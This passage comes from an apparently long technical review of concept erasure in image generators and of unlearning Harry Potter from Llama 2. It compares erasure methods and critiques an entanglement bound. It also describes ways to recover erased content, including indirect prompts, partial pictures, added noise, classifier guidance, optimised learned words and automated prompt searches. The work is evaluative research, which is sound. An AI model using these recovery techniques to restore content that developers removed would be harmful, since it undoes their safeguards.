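- Neighbour preservation (NP) divides each neighbour's recognition rate after erasure by its rate before, and averages the results over all neighbours.

An ideal method would have a UA of 100%, an IRR near zero and an NP of 100%. The table gives percentages averaged over the five targets.

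| Method | How it works | UA | IRR | NP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No erasure | 0.0 | 58.7 | 100.0 |
| STEREO | Searches for inputs that revive the target, then trains against them | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| SEOT | Adjusts the prompt's vectors during generation | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| UCE | Edits the cross-attention matrices | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SLD | Steers each denoising step away from the target | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |

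STEREO removed nearly everything, including most of the neighbours, while SEOT kept the neighbours but failed to block many targets. None of the thirteen methods averaged both a UA above 90% and an NP above 80%. TRUST, which fine-tunes only the parts of the network most associated with the target, came fairly close, with a UA of 94.2% and an NP of 76.4%. For twelve of the methods, unrelated controls kept at least 85% of their original recognition rate, so the damage was concentrated near the target.

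The results for horses are consistent with the formulas. The original model drew a horse for 75.5% of the indirect prompts. ESD removed 80% of the horses that prompts named but only 56% of those they implied, leaving an IRR of 33.5%. SEOT removed 82% of the named horses and 49% of the implied ones. However, Wang and colleagues used the version of ESD that trains the cross-attention layers. ESD's inventors recommend that version for artists' names and not for objects, so the other version might have removed more of the implied horses.

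### Measuring leaks against the original model

Averages over the five targets obscure large differences in how well the indirect prompts worked before erasure. On the original model, they produced the target 96% of the time for cats, 85.5% for bears, 27% for dogs and only 9.5% for castles. ESD's IRR of 6.5% for castles is therefore weak evidence of erasure, since the prompts rarely produced castles in the first place. For dogs, a method called AdvUnlearn had an IRR of 20% despite its high UA of 96%, so the indirect prompts still produced dogs about three quarters as often as before. SEOT's IRR for dogs was 30%, slightly higher than the original model's 27%.

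UCE leaked more through direct prompts (19.4%) than through indirect ones (10.5%), although a method tied to the target's name should leak mostly through indirect prompts. Part of the reason is that the original model also produced fewer targets from indirect prompts. Relative to that model, about 19% of the named targets and 18% of the implied ones survived, which still shows no special weakness to indirect prompts. The 10.5% average is also misleading. The standard deviation of UCE's IRR across the five targets was 23.4 points, almost the largest possible for five non-negative numbers with that mean, so one target came back about half the time and the other four hardly ever did.

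This also matters for the theory, because Wang and colleagues use IRR as a stand-in for a method's worst leak over all prompts. For UCE, the worst leak is at least 19.4%.

In a few cases erasure seemed to make indirect prompts work better. They produced a butterfly 12.2% of the time in the original model, 28.9% after ESD and 37.3% after another method, EraseDiff. The classifier may explain this, though nobody has checked. Its labels for this test also included "monarch butterfly" and "swallowtail", so it could have assigned one of those to the original model's detailed butterflies and "butterfly" to the vaguer ones that remained after erasure.

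There is also some doubt about what a correct picture would be. A jockey at a racetrack is normally on a horse, and someone who types that prompt probably expects to see one. But a generator given "videogame, plumber" can draw a plumber who isn't Mario without ignoring any part of the request. A low IRR for horses means the model has learned to leave out something the prompt implies. A developer who wants no horses has asked for this, but it makes horses a harsher test than most copyrighted characters.

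The study had no baseline model trained without pictures of horses. Such a model might learn little about what jockeys look like, because removing every picture of a horse from the training data would also remove most pictures of jockeys, saddles and polo.

### Why erasing horses might harm donkeys

Wang and colleagues argue that no method can avoid the conflict when the target shares its internal representation with other concepts. They record the activations in one cross-attention layer halfway through generation and average them over the image, so that each prompt becomes a single point in a high-dimensional space. The points from prompts that produce horses form the horse region. Points from prompts about donkeys and ponies lie near this region, and some fall inside it.

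The entanglement coefficient κ is the fraction of the target's region that other concepts' regions also cover:

κ = volume(target region ∩ all other regions) / volume(target region)

The researchers extend each region by a small radius before comparing them. They can't compute volumes in so many dimensions, so they estimate κ from 50 prompts per concept. A target's point counts as shared if a neighbour's point lies closer to it than the typical distance between two of the target's own points. The estimates are 0.27 for castle, 0.77 for cat, 0.81 for horse, 0.82 for bear and 0.89 for dog.

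The argument then sets a minimum on the damage. Let ε be the highest probability, over all possible prompts, that the edited model draws the target. Let γ be an upper limit on the average distance that the edit moves the activations of prompts for other concepts. The proof also assumes that moving a prompt's activations by a distance *d* changes the probability of a horse by at most *L* × *d*, for some constant *L*.

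1. Take a prompt that always produced a horse. Erasure must lower its probability from 1 to ε or less, a change of at least 1 − ε.
2. By the smoothness assumption, the edit must have moved that prompt's activations by at least (1 − ε)/*L*.
3. Some prompts for other concepts have activations inside the horse region, so the edit moves them at least as far.
4. If these make up at least a fraction κ of all prompts for other concepts, the average movement is at least κ(1 − ε)/*L*. Hence

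γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/*L*

If κ is above zero, perfect erasure (ε = 0) and perfect preservation (γ = 0) can't occur together. The bound also ranks targets by difficulty. The researchers estimated *L* at 0.174 from pairs of prompts that differed by anything from a synonym to an entirely different object. With ε = 0.05, the edit must move a target prompt by at least 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5 units. Multiplying this by κ gives the minimum average movement of other concepts, which is about 1.5 units when the target is a castle and 4.9 when it is a dog.

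STEREO's NP follows this order, at 32.0% for castle, 27.6% for cat, 14.7% for horse, 13.8% for bear and 1.8% for dog. Among the targets with full results, only castle and snake (κ = 0.37) had a method that scored above 90% on UA and above 80% on NP. SEOT, for example, scored 98.0% on UA and 98.2% on NP for castle. For five further targets, NP averaged over four methods also fell as κ rose, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%.

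The researchers also measured how far STEREO moved the neighbours' activations and solved the bound for *L*. They got values between 0.0032 and 0.0035 for the five targets, which they take as a sign that STEREO operates close to the limit. But this *L* comes from the same data that the bound is supposed to predict, so the only test is whether the five values agree. They agree partly because the calculation combines κ from one layer with movements from another. In the layer where the researchers measured the movements, κ is 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat, although STEREO moved the cat's neighbours three times as far as the castle's. With κ taken from that layer, the values of *L* no longer agree closely, ranging from about 0.0015 to 0.0050.

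### A gap in the proof

Step 4 has a more basic problem. κ measures how much of the horse region other concepts cover, but the proof requires the share of prompts for other concepts that fall inside the horse region. Other concepts can cover nearly all of the horse region even when only a tiny share of their prompts fall inside it.

The classifier's list has 64 concepts besides "horse", and the researchers found seven neighbours of "horse". Even if every prompt for those seven fell inside the horse region, they would account for only 7/64, or 11%, of the prompts for other concepts, whereas the bound for horses uses 81%.

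Wang and colleagues do state this step openly as an assumption. They say it holds when activations spread roughly evenly within each concept's region. That isn't enough, because the share also depends on how many other concepts there are and how large their regions are. The proof can be repaired by replacing κ with *m*, the actual share of other concepts' prompts that land in the target's region:

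γ ≥ *m*(1 − ε)/*L*

This still rules out perfect erasure with perfect preservation whenever *m* is above zero. But it no longer implies that a target with a higher κ must cause more damage, which the experiments were meant to confirm. If the average covered only neighbours, *m* could be much larger, and the researchers could estimate *m* from the activations they already have.

Step 3 is also doubtful. It assumes that an edit moves two prompts by similar amounts if their activations are close together in one layer. But an edit to the cross-attention matrices acts on the words' vectors, so it can treat "donkey" and "horse" differently even when the resulting activations are alike. A donkey's activations could also move a long way and still produce a donkey, because the smoothness assumption limits how much a picture can change for a given movement but doesn't guarantee any change.

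The theorem covers only methods that work by moving activations. A program that discarded finished pictures containing a horse could leave donkeys unaffected, as long as its classifier could tell the two apart. At most, then, the theorem describes the side effects of editing a representation that several concepts share. Those side effects seem real in practice, whether or not the proof holds, since none of the thirteen methods avoided them on average.

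There is less evidence from newer generators. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, ESD did more damage to neighbours when κ was higher, but the researchers tried only three targets. The κ for castle was 0.72 on SDXL and 0.27 on the older model, so κ depends on the network as well as the concept. On FLUX, a more recent generator with a different design, ESD reduced NP to between 36% and 41% and barely affected unrelated controls. The researchers couldn't test the role of κ on FLUX because their estimate was near 1 even for airplanes and teapots. All these targets are objects, so the method remains untested on artistic styles, real people and harmful content, which developers most want to erase.

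### Whether a labrador is a neighbour

The study's neighbours of "dog" are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, all of which are dogs. A method that truly erased dogs would have to erase these too, and its NP would fall for that reason alone. STEREO's NP of 1.8% for dogs, the most striking figure in the study, may be low largely because STEREO erased dogs as intended.

The same problem affects horses to a lesser degree, because the list includes mares, stallions and foals along with donkeys, zebras and mules. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse's points, while donkeys cover 41%, zebras 30% and mules 22%. If only donkeys, zebras and mules were counted, κ for "horse" would be between 0.41 and 0.81. Castle's neighbours, such as palaces and cathedrals, are mostly different kinds of building. Castle and dog therefore differ both in overlap and in whether their neighbours are examples of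 the target. This second difference can't explain all the results, since snakes have a low κ although their neighbours are all snakes, and STEREO also damaged palaces and cathedrals.

This also affects the erasure scores. If an edited model draws a horse and the classifier labels it "mare", the picture counts as a successful erasure. The researchers report that their classifier identifies 97% of targets correctly with very few false alarms. But they checked this by testing whether it could tell the five targets apart, and a horse is much easier to tell from a castle than from a mare.

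Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, take the opposite view of such cases. They arrange concepts in a tree, with "vehicle" above "car" and "car" above "red car", and expect an erasure to remove everything below the target. By this standard, the erasure of "dog" is incomplete if the model can still generate a labrador. They tested six erasure methods, including ESD and UCE, on 5,056 prompts built from 79 common objects with optional words for size, colour and material.

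When a broad category was erased, its members still appeared in more than 80% of cases across six categories. Someone who erased "vehicle" could still get a car by typing "car". Such prompts omit the target's name and don't rely on a surrounding scene, which is further evidence that the edit is tied to the word. Erasing the members one after another worked better than erasing them all at once or erasing only the category.

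Among prompts that should have stopped working, the share of pictures still showing the erased concept fell from about 93% to between 23% and 34%, depending on the method. The share of correct pictures for everything else fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, and concepts close to the target fell the most. These losses are much larger than those Wang and colleagues found for unrelated objects. Long descriptions such as "a small red wooden car" may be easier to disrupt, though the original model handled them well.

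Saha and colleagues also found that the erased object's description could transfer to another object. After they erased "couch", a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant produced two blue potted plants. They measured this leakage at 17 to 26%, depending on the method, which was higher than in the unedited model. An edit aimed at the word "couch" could easily have this effect, because it leaves "blue" in the prompt but removes the object that "blue" described.

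### Erasing with varied descriptions

If erasure fails because it is tied to a single word, an obvious remedy is to train on more varied prompts. In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) first tested an unedited Stable Diffusion by adding random noise to the vectors for "a photo of a church". At a moderate noise level, a classifier still had "church" among its top five guesses for 91% of the pictures, compared with 100% without noise. Many different vectors can therefore produce a church, and an edit that changes the model's response to only one of them may leave the others still producing churches.

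Simply adding descriptions to the training prompts has a drawback. If a developer trains "a horse in a snowy field" towards a neutral picture, the model may lose snowy fields as well as horses. Pham and colleagues therefore put the same context on both sides. In a pair for horses, the edited model's output for "a horse in a snowy field" would have to match the original model's output for "an animal in a snowy field". The loss for each pair is

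‖ε_new(context + target) − ε_old(context + replacement)‖²

The snowy field appears in both prompts, so the horse is the main thing left for the model to change. For UCE and similar methods, which work on vectors, the researchers blend a small amount of related concepts into the target's vector and add those concepts to the list of things to preserve.

They compared the approaches by erasing five objects at once with ESD. Plain ESD stopped 89% of the target pictures and kept 47% of the others. Adding descriptions on one side stopped 99% of the target pictures but kept only 35% of the others. With matched pairs, ESD stopped 95% and kept 73%, improving on plain ESD in both respects. This suggests that part of the damage in earlier studies came from crude training signals rather than unavoidable overlap.

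The gains were less consistent elsewhere. Over five base methods and five kinds of target, the varied version won 37 of 50 comparisons, tied 6 and lost 7. With UCE, it made Mario slightly more recognisable after erasure. The researchers also tried prompts that suggest Mario without naming him, following the method of He and colleagues. The varied version produced weaker likenesses than the base method, but they report this test for only one base method.

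The training prompts still contain the target's name. "Henry Cavill waving" and "Henry Cavill smiling" vary the context around the actor's name, which the method is designed to preserve. The method doesn't train on prompts like "a jockey at the racetrack", so any effect on them has to come from generalisation. If a racetrack scene were used as a context for "horse", the matched pair would teach the model to keep the racetrack and anything else in the scene that suggests horses.

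George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, define the target by what the picture shows instead. For any prompt, the edited model should produce each picture *x* with probability

P_new(*x* | prompt) ∝ P_old(*x* | prompt) × exp(−*E*(*x*))

where *E*(*x*) is zero for pictures without a horse and grows with the strength of the evidence for one. Pictures without horses keep their probabilities relative to one another, and the model needs no replacement concept. The rule is the same whether the prompt contains "horse" or "jockey", and a donkey loses nothing as long as *E* doesn't mistake it for a horse. In practice, *E* comes from a model that compares pictures with short phrases naming the target, and the method succeeds only as far as training can bring the generator close to the ideal distribution. George and colleagues report better preservation than earlier methods for objects, styles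 and characters.

By this definition, the edited model should respond to the racetrack prompt by drawing whatever the original drew on the rare occasions when it left out the horse, perhaps a jockey standing by the rails. That model would pass every text-prompt test described here, but its weights could still contain knowledge of horses, which a partial picture or a little further training might bring out.

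## Erased images recovered from partial pictures instead of words

A diffusion model receives both the prompt and the unfinished picture at every denoising step. A tester can therefore give the model part of a picture, such as a church with its middle blanked out, and see how the model completes it. Like an indirect prompt, a partial picture supplies the target's usual surroundings and leaves out most of the target. It also gets around edits that act on words, such as UCE's, because visual clues don't pass through the edited matrices.

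Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, used partial pictures and several other tests to check whether image models could still draw concepts after erasure. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, targeting ten kinds of object, including churches, parachutes and golf balls, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol.

### Avoidance and destruction

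An edit could stop a model from drawing churches in two ways, and Bayes' rule separates them:

P(*x* | church) ∝ P(*x*) × P(church | *x*)

P(*x*) is the probability that the model draws picture *x* without a prompt, and P(church | *x*) measures how well the word "church" fits the picture, as in ESD's formula. The guidance formula has the same two parts. Apart from its sign and scale, a noise estimate gives the direction of change that would make the picture more probable. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the empty-prompt estimate corresponds to P(*x*), and the difference ε(church) − ε(empty) corresponds to P(church | *x*).

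Guidance-based avoidance, as Lu and colleagues call it, disrupts the second factor. The word "church" no longer steers the model towards churches, but the model is about as likely as before to draw one without a prompt. Destruction-based removal lowers the first factor, the probability the model assigns to pictures of churches. The word still steers the model towards churches, but the model should rarely draw one whatever the input. A method can do some of both.

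The seven methods include UCE, ESD-x, which trains the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u, which trains the rest. RECE repeats UCE-style edits on inputs that still bring the target back, and STEREO trains against such inputs. Gradient ascent trains the model in reverse on pictures of the target. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the target better, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction.

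### Pictures with a missing part

In the first test, the researchers took a picture of the erased concept, such as a church, covered its centre with a white square about a fifth of the picture's area, and had the model fill it in. If erasure only made the model avoid churches, it should fill the square with more of the church, because the surrounding picture makes a church probable even without the word. It should fill the square with something else if its knowledge of churches was destroyed.

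A classifier recognised the target in 62 to 69% of the completed pictures after erasure, compared with 78% for the original model. These scores may overstate how badly the methods failed. Gradient ascent scored 62%, yet it almost never drew the target in the other tests. With four fifths of a church still visible, a classifier may well answer "church" whatever is in the middle.

A second measure deals with this problem by scoring only the filled square. It uses CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a text. The original model's squares scored 29.5, compared with about 27 for UCE and ESD-x, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 22.7 for STEREO. When the researchers gave only the target's name, UCE's pictures scored 22.4 and gradient ascent's 24.3. The surroundings therefore helped UCE's model a good deal and gradient ascent's hardly at all, although the comparison is rough because the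 name-only scores cover whole pictures.

The second test supplies a picture from a much earlier stage of generation. The original model starts with random noise and a prompt for the target, runs 5 or 10 of the usual 50 steps, and hands the result to the erased model to finish. Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Concealment?*, had already tried such handovers. In one of their examples, ESD-x had erased Van Gogh's style from a model, but the model painted in that style again after the original model did the first quarter of the steps. They call this concealment rather than forgetting. In another example, which used a different method to erase nudity, the nudity did not reappear.

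After 5 steps a picture is still mostly noise, so the erased model has to supply nearly all the detail. UCE's model still produced a recognisable target 42.7% of the time, compared with 1.1% for gradient ascent's and 3.2% for STEREO's. This contrast is the study's best evidence that UCE's model wasn't just continuing the partial picture. If 5 steps were enough for any competent generator to finish the church, the other two models should have finished it too. General damage can't explain their failure, since both still drew about 52% of the other targets correctly.

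But the control is incomplete, because gradient ascent may have trained its model to turn churches into something else, which a model that had never seen a church wouldn't do. Later handovers are also harder to interpret, because the original model has drawn more of the picture. With 10 steps, STEREO's rate rose to 21.2% and UCE's to 62.1%.

### Added noise and an outside guide

Many samplers add no randomness after the initial noise, so each starting point leads to exactly one picture. Lu and colleagues instead added fresh noise at every step, in larger amounts than standard samplers use. If a model merely avoids churches, its guidance steers the picture away from them, but the added noise may still produce a partial picture that the model will complete as a church. If the model's knowledge of churches has been destroyed, there should be few such partial pictures.

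Standard samplers that add some randomness produced much of the effect without the extra noise. Prompted with the target's name, UCE's model drew the target 4.4% of the time in the main test, 17 to 18% with those samplers, and 21.9% with the extra noise. UCE's low score on direct prompts therefore depended partly on the sampler. The 21.9% figure is generous because the researchers made 24 pictures per prompt and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the target. The extra noise made more difference to ESD-u, raising its rate from about 13% to 27.7%.

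The researchers also sketch a proof that added noise gives an erased concept a probability above zero. The proof assumes that traces of the concept remain in the model, which is the point in dispute. Its conclusion is also weak. Enough random noise gives every picture some probability, even a picture of a church from a generator that was never trained on churches, so only the recovery rates are informative.

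The next test replaces the broken guidance with a small, separate classifier, which the researchers trained to estimate whether an unfinished picture contains the target at any stage of denoising. At each step, they moved the picture slightly in the direction that raised the classifier's confidence. In Bayes' rule, the classifier provides a new P(church | *x*), while P(*x*) still comes from the erased model. The model should start drawing churches again if it had only learned to avoid them, but if its knowledge of churches was destroyed, the classifier should be pulling towards pictures that the model hardly ever produces.

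The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the target. The figures for classifier guidance come from Papernotes' *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, an online summary of the study. The summary doesn't list ESD-u for this test. The last column gives the recognition rate for targets the model was supposed to keep.

| Method | Name only | Original model draws first 5 steps | Extra noise | Classifier guidance | Classifier and noise | Other targets |
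|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 20.3 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 35.1 | 60.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 27.7 | – | – | 70.4 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 47.8 | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 45.6 | 75.6 | 75.0 |

UCE and ESD-x closely fit the description of avoidance. With a classifier and extra noise, their models drew the erased target about as often as they drew targets that had not been erased. The researchers searched over 24 guidance strengths, which inflates these rates, and the classifier was trained on pictures of the target, so it may have supplied some of the knowledge. But the same kind of help barely changed the result for gradient ascent.

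The task vector method is harder to classify. It resisted the 5-step handover almost completely, but the classifier recovered erased images in 30% of cases, so a developer who ran only the handover test would have judged the method much too favourably. STEREO seems to destroy the knowledge in most tests, but this is less clear when the classifier and noise are combined. The three methods that best resisted the handover also did the most damage to other targets, as in the horse experiments.

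### What appears in the target's place

In the last test, the researchers erased each concept at increasing strengths, prompted the model with only the concept's name, and looked at what it drew. If the guidance is broken, the replacements should vary, because the name no longer steers the model toward any particular image. If the guidance still works but the target has become improbable, the model should produce much the same replacement each time, a more probable image close to the target.

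Gradient ascent and the task vector method tended to settle on one replacement, and their pictures moved steadily away from the target as the erasure grew stronger. Both versions of ESD changed the pictures more abruptly and produced more varied replacements. This agrees with the other tests, but it is weaker evidence, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, because avoidance can also produce consistent replacements. If a developer used UCE to redirect "church" to "barn", the model would presumably draw barns every time without losing any of its knowledge of churches.

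### Learned words and the methods that followed

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) provided the first broad evidence that models could still draw concepts that had been erased from them. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, they examined all seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of in September 2023. Without changing each model's weights, they optimised the vector of an invented word until the model, given that word, reproduced the content of a few example pictures.

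For ten kinds of object, ESD had reduced recognition of the target from 77.9% to 0.2%, and the invented words brought it back to 60.1%. For UCE, they raised recognition from 2.9% to 59.4%. Recovery from ESD ranged from 28.6% for golf balls to 94.2% for parachutes, excluding cassette players, which even the original model rarely drew recognisably. For the faces of two film actors, average recognition under ESD rose from 0.4% to 60.7%. Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods were a kind of "input filtering", in which the model stops responding to certain words but keeps the concept. In the few cases where they struggled to find a word that worked, the erased model also drew unrelated things badly.

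STEREO, RECE and AdvUnlearn later built such searches into the erasure itself, with varying success. When Lu and colleagues ran a similar search for learned words, they recovered the target from UCE's model 71.2% of the time, from RECE's 58.2% and from STEREO's only 6.3%. A search for misleading prompt text had succeeded against RECE's model only 7.2% of the time, so training against one kind of search doesn't guarantee resistance to another. In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for starting noise instead of words, and often regenerated erased images even from the hardened models.

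### What a search can force out of a generator

If someone can freely choose a model's input to match a target picture, the input itself can encode that picture. A recovered concept may therefore come from the optimisation and not from the model, which Papernotes lists among the study's limitations.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 works on a compressed version of each picture, made up of 16,384 numbers, and its starting noise has the same number. With a sampler that adds no further randomness, a tester can run the process approximately backwards from a finished picture to its starting noise. There may therefore be starting noise that encodes a church and produces one even in a model that has never seen a church. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a set of erasure tests that includes starting points derived from pictures, describes such a starting point as something that "inherently preserves concept-related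 information".

Rusanovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, found many different starting noises from which an erased model produced the same picture, and they suggest that complete erasure may be impossible in practice. But the same result would be expected if the search could make a model reproduce any picture, including one of something it never learned. To test this, they cut a picture of a church into patches, shuffled them and searched for a starting noise that would reproduce the jumble. The search partly succeeded, but the noise it found was less probable as a random draw and the reproduction was less accurate. They take this as a sign that the method still distinguishes what a model knows from what it doesn't. An intact picture of something absent from the training data would have been a better test, because a jumble of patches is a poor stand-in for an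 unknown concept.

A learned word can store less of a picture. In this version of Stable Diffusion, it consists of 768 numbers and has to work from any starting noise, so it can't store one particular church. It can still act as a very precise description, which a model that knows walls, towers and pointed windows might use to assemble something that passes for a church.

The extra-noise test is much less open to the objection. Choosing the best of 24 pictures supplies at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, of information about the target, which is too little to describe a church. However, it can exaggerate how often the model draws one. The 5-step handover involves no search either, but the unfinished picture comes from a model that can draw the target, so it could contain much information about it. Finding out how much a generator must already have learned about the target to use that information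 requires testing one that never learned it.

### Models that never saw the target

Pham and colleagues made two small comparisons of this kind. In the first, they learned words for four film characters in the original Stable Diffusion. They searched a LAION collection related to the model's training data and found many copies of pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, few or none of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spider-Man 2099. The learned words reproduced the two common characters much better than the two rare ones. In the second comparison, they trained two small generators on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without zeros. A learned word for zero worked worse in the generator trained without zeros.

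Both results suggest that a search can't easily create what a model has never learned, but Pham and colleagues show only sample pictures, without success rates, so there is no baseline to subtract from the 60% recovered after ESD. Results described as "worse" may also be partly successful, and a model that has learned to draw 6, 8 and 9 can already draw a loop.

Nobody seems to have run the partial-picture tests on a generator trained without the target, and the result could change how we interpret both ends of the table. If such a generator finished a church after a 5-step handover 2% of the time, UCE's excess recovery would be about 41 points, nearly all of its 42.7%, and gradient ascent's model would look much like one that had never learned about churches. If the untrained generator managed 35%, UCE's excess would be only about 8 points, and gradient ascent's would be 34 points below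 zero. That would mean gradient ascent's model had learned to steer unfinished pictures away from churches, so "destruction" would be the wrong word for it.

A first attempt could use the digit generators. The one trained on all ten digits could draw the first tenth of a zero, which would then be the starting point for the one trained without zeros.

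## Harry Potter unlearned by a language model

The image tests had no baseline model that had never seen the target. One well-known unlearning method for text tries to imitate such a model. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, applied it to Llama 2 7B, a chat model whose 7 billion weights Meta had made public. Pretraining had taken more than 184,000 hours of processor time, so retraining without the Harry Potter books would have been too expensive. Instead, the two Microsoft researchers estimated, for each token in the books, what a model that had never read them would predict next, and fine-tuned Llama 2 to make that prediction.

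They had considered gradient ascent, which would make the books' text less probable. But most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. If a passage reads "Hello. My name is Harry", gradient ascent mainly damages the model's ability to continue "my name is". And if training makes "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, "Hermione" becomes the most likely answer. Training therefore had to give the model a plausible alternative to predict.

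### How the replacement labels work

To find these alternatives, Eldan and Russinovich first trained a copy of Llama 2 further on the books (2.1 million tokens) and on synthetic discussions of them (1 million tokens). This reinforced model turns to Harry Potter at the slightest excuse. It completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, for example, although the prompt mentions nothing from the books. Tokens that score higher in the reinforced model than in the original probably have something to do with Harry Potter, so the method marks them down. If *v* stands for the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities, the generic prediction is

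*v*_generic = *v*_original − α × max(0, *v*_reinforced − *v*_original)

The researchers set α to 5. In an invented example, suppose the original model scores "Ron" at 8 and "Sarah" at 6, and the reinforced model scores them at 9 and 6. The new score for "Ron" is 8 − 5 × (9 − 8) = 3, while "Sarah" stays at 6 and so becomes the label.

The formula fails when the original model is already almost certain of the answer, because further training can hardly raise that answer's score. On its own, the formula had no effect on a prompt as basic as "Harry Potter's best friends are". The researchers therefore had GPT‑4 list about 1,500 distinctive terms from the books and give a generic replacement for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Ron" became "Tom". They ran the original Llama 2 on the translated text and used its predictions in place of *v*_original, because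 the model is less likely to predict that a boy studies magic when he is called Jon instead of Harry.

In the last step, Llama 2 received the original text of the books as input and the generic predictions as the correct answers. In one passage, the input mentioned Hermione and Ron, but the correct answer was "Jack" where the book has "Harry". About 150 training steps, or roughly one hour of processor time, were enough.

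Image erasure methods such as ESD and UCE aim at the target's name. In the Harry Potter work, the training inputs also contained the context in which the target usually appears, and Eldan and Russinovich say they wanted to break the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic" rather than delete either one. That should make the unlearned model more resistant to indirect prompts, at least those that read like passages from a novel.

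Eldan and Russinovich measured the model's remaining knowledge of Harry Potter with 300 prompts based on passages from the books. GPT‑4 graded the completions, and details unique to Harry Potter counted five times as much as wizard themes that the prompt hadn't suggested. The resulting "familiarity" score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 after unlearning. Accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by at most about three percentage points. The researchers concluded that they had "effectively" erased the model's ability to produce or recall Harry Potter content.

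The researchers also found a few leaks, and the two they show came from indirect prompts. Asked for famous fictional schools, the model included Hogwarts, though it assigned the school to a "Harry Hex" series. Asked for the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents, it answered "Mudblood". Neither word was in its prompt, so the model must have retrieved both from memory. The researchers describe such leaks as Wikipedia-level knowledge, which may have come from training text outside their forget set. They published the model and invited others to look for more leaks.

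### What other testers found

Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, tried ten informal prompts, of which two produced answers that named Harry Potter and two came close. Plain descriptions, such as one of a boy who lived under the stairs, led only to generic stories. Prompts that used the books' own vocabulary got closer to Harry Potter. When asked about muggles, the model once mentioned a "harry harris series" and once "the Harry Potter book series by Terry Pratchett". It had evidently kept some link from "muggle" to "Harry Potter" but not, at least in that answer, the link to J. K. Rowling. Ten prompts are too few to establish a rate, and Shostack didn't try them on the original Llama 2, which might also have told a generic story about a boy under the stairs. Shostack suggests testing in the same way whether a model has forgotten a real person, by describing the person's work and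 leaving out the name.

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo et al., 2024) was the most thorough early examination of the unlearned model. It reported that the model's familiarity with Harry Potter was 77% lower than the original model's, compared with the 98% drop that Eldan and Russinovich had reported. When the prompt included the first few lines of the first book, or a summary, the unlearned model's score rose and came closer to the original's. The added text can't fully explain the narrower gap, because the original model received it too.

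The unlearning also carried over partly to other languages. Both models scored much lower with Spanish and Russian prompts than with English ones, and the unlearned model still scored below the original. However, *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) shows the unlearned model correctly placing Dumbledore and Snape in Rowling's novels when asked in Russian.

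On Harry Potter trivia, however, the unlearned model did better than the original on short-answer questions and almost as well on questions with two options. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity score overstated the method's success, because a high score requires text full of Harry Potter terms, which the fine-tuning had taught the model to avoid. As a side effect, the method reduced the model's familiarity with two related topics, English mythology and the production of the films.

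The model lost much of its ability to continue stories about Harry Potter but kept most of its ability to answer questions about him. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) found the opposite pattern in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*. They trained small language models from scratch on biographies of invented people, then used gradient ascent to unlearn questions and answers about some of them. In the smallest model, accuracy on those questions fell below 20%, but the model could still complete many sentences from the biographies. It retained about 20 percentage points more accuracy for people whose biographies had appeared ten times as often in training. In both studies, suppression worked best on the kind of text the researchers had used for unlearning.

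The frequency effect suggests that Harry Potter is hard to unlearn, since the web contains so much about him. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) also found that larger models have more trouble forgetting popular entities and often lose related knowledge in the process.

### An automated search for leaks

In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) applied the same method to three more models and used an automated search to find prompt additions that would bring back the models' knowledge of Harry Potter. The table gives the percentage of about 250 prompts that led to at least one correct reference.

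| Model | Original | After unlearning | After unlearning, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.7 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6 | 22.7 | 67.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.7 | 15.5 | 53.4 |

The search raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate above the original model's rate without the search, and raised Llama 2 13B's to about three quarters of its original model's rate. To and Le take this as evidence of concealment. Some of the rise must come from the search, because it rewarded responses that opened by naming Harry Potter. To and Le don't report rates with the search for the original models or for a model that wasn't trained on the books, although they had such a model and used it for another measurement.

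OPT 2.7B gives a rough idea of what the search can do alone, since it produced no references even before unlearning and the search raised its rate to only 5.2%. The models that reached 53% and 67% are far above that, so they probably retained a good deal. Llama 2 7B, the model that Eldan and Russinovich had published, reached 8.4%, barely above OPT's rate. Anyone who ran only this test might have concluded that it had forgotten the books, but its answers to the trivia questions showed that it had not.

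### Gradient ascent with a penalty

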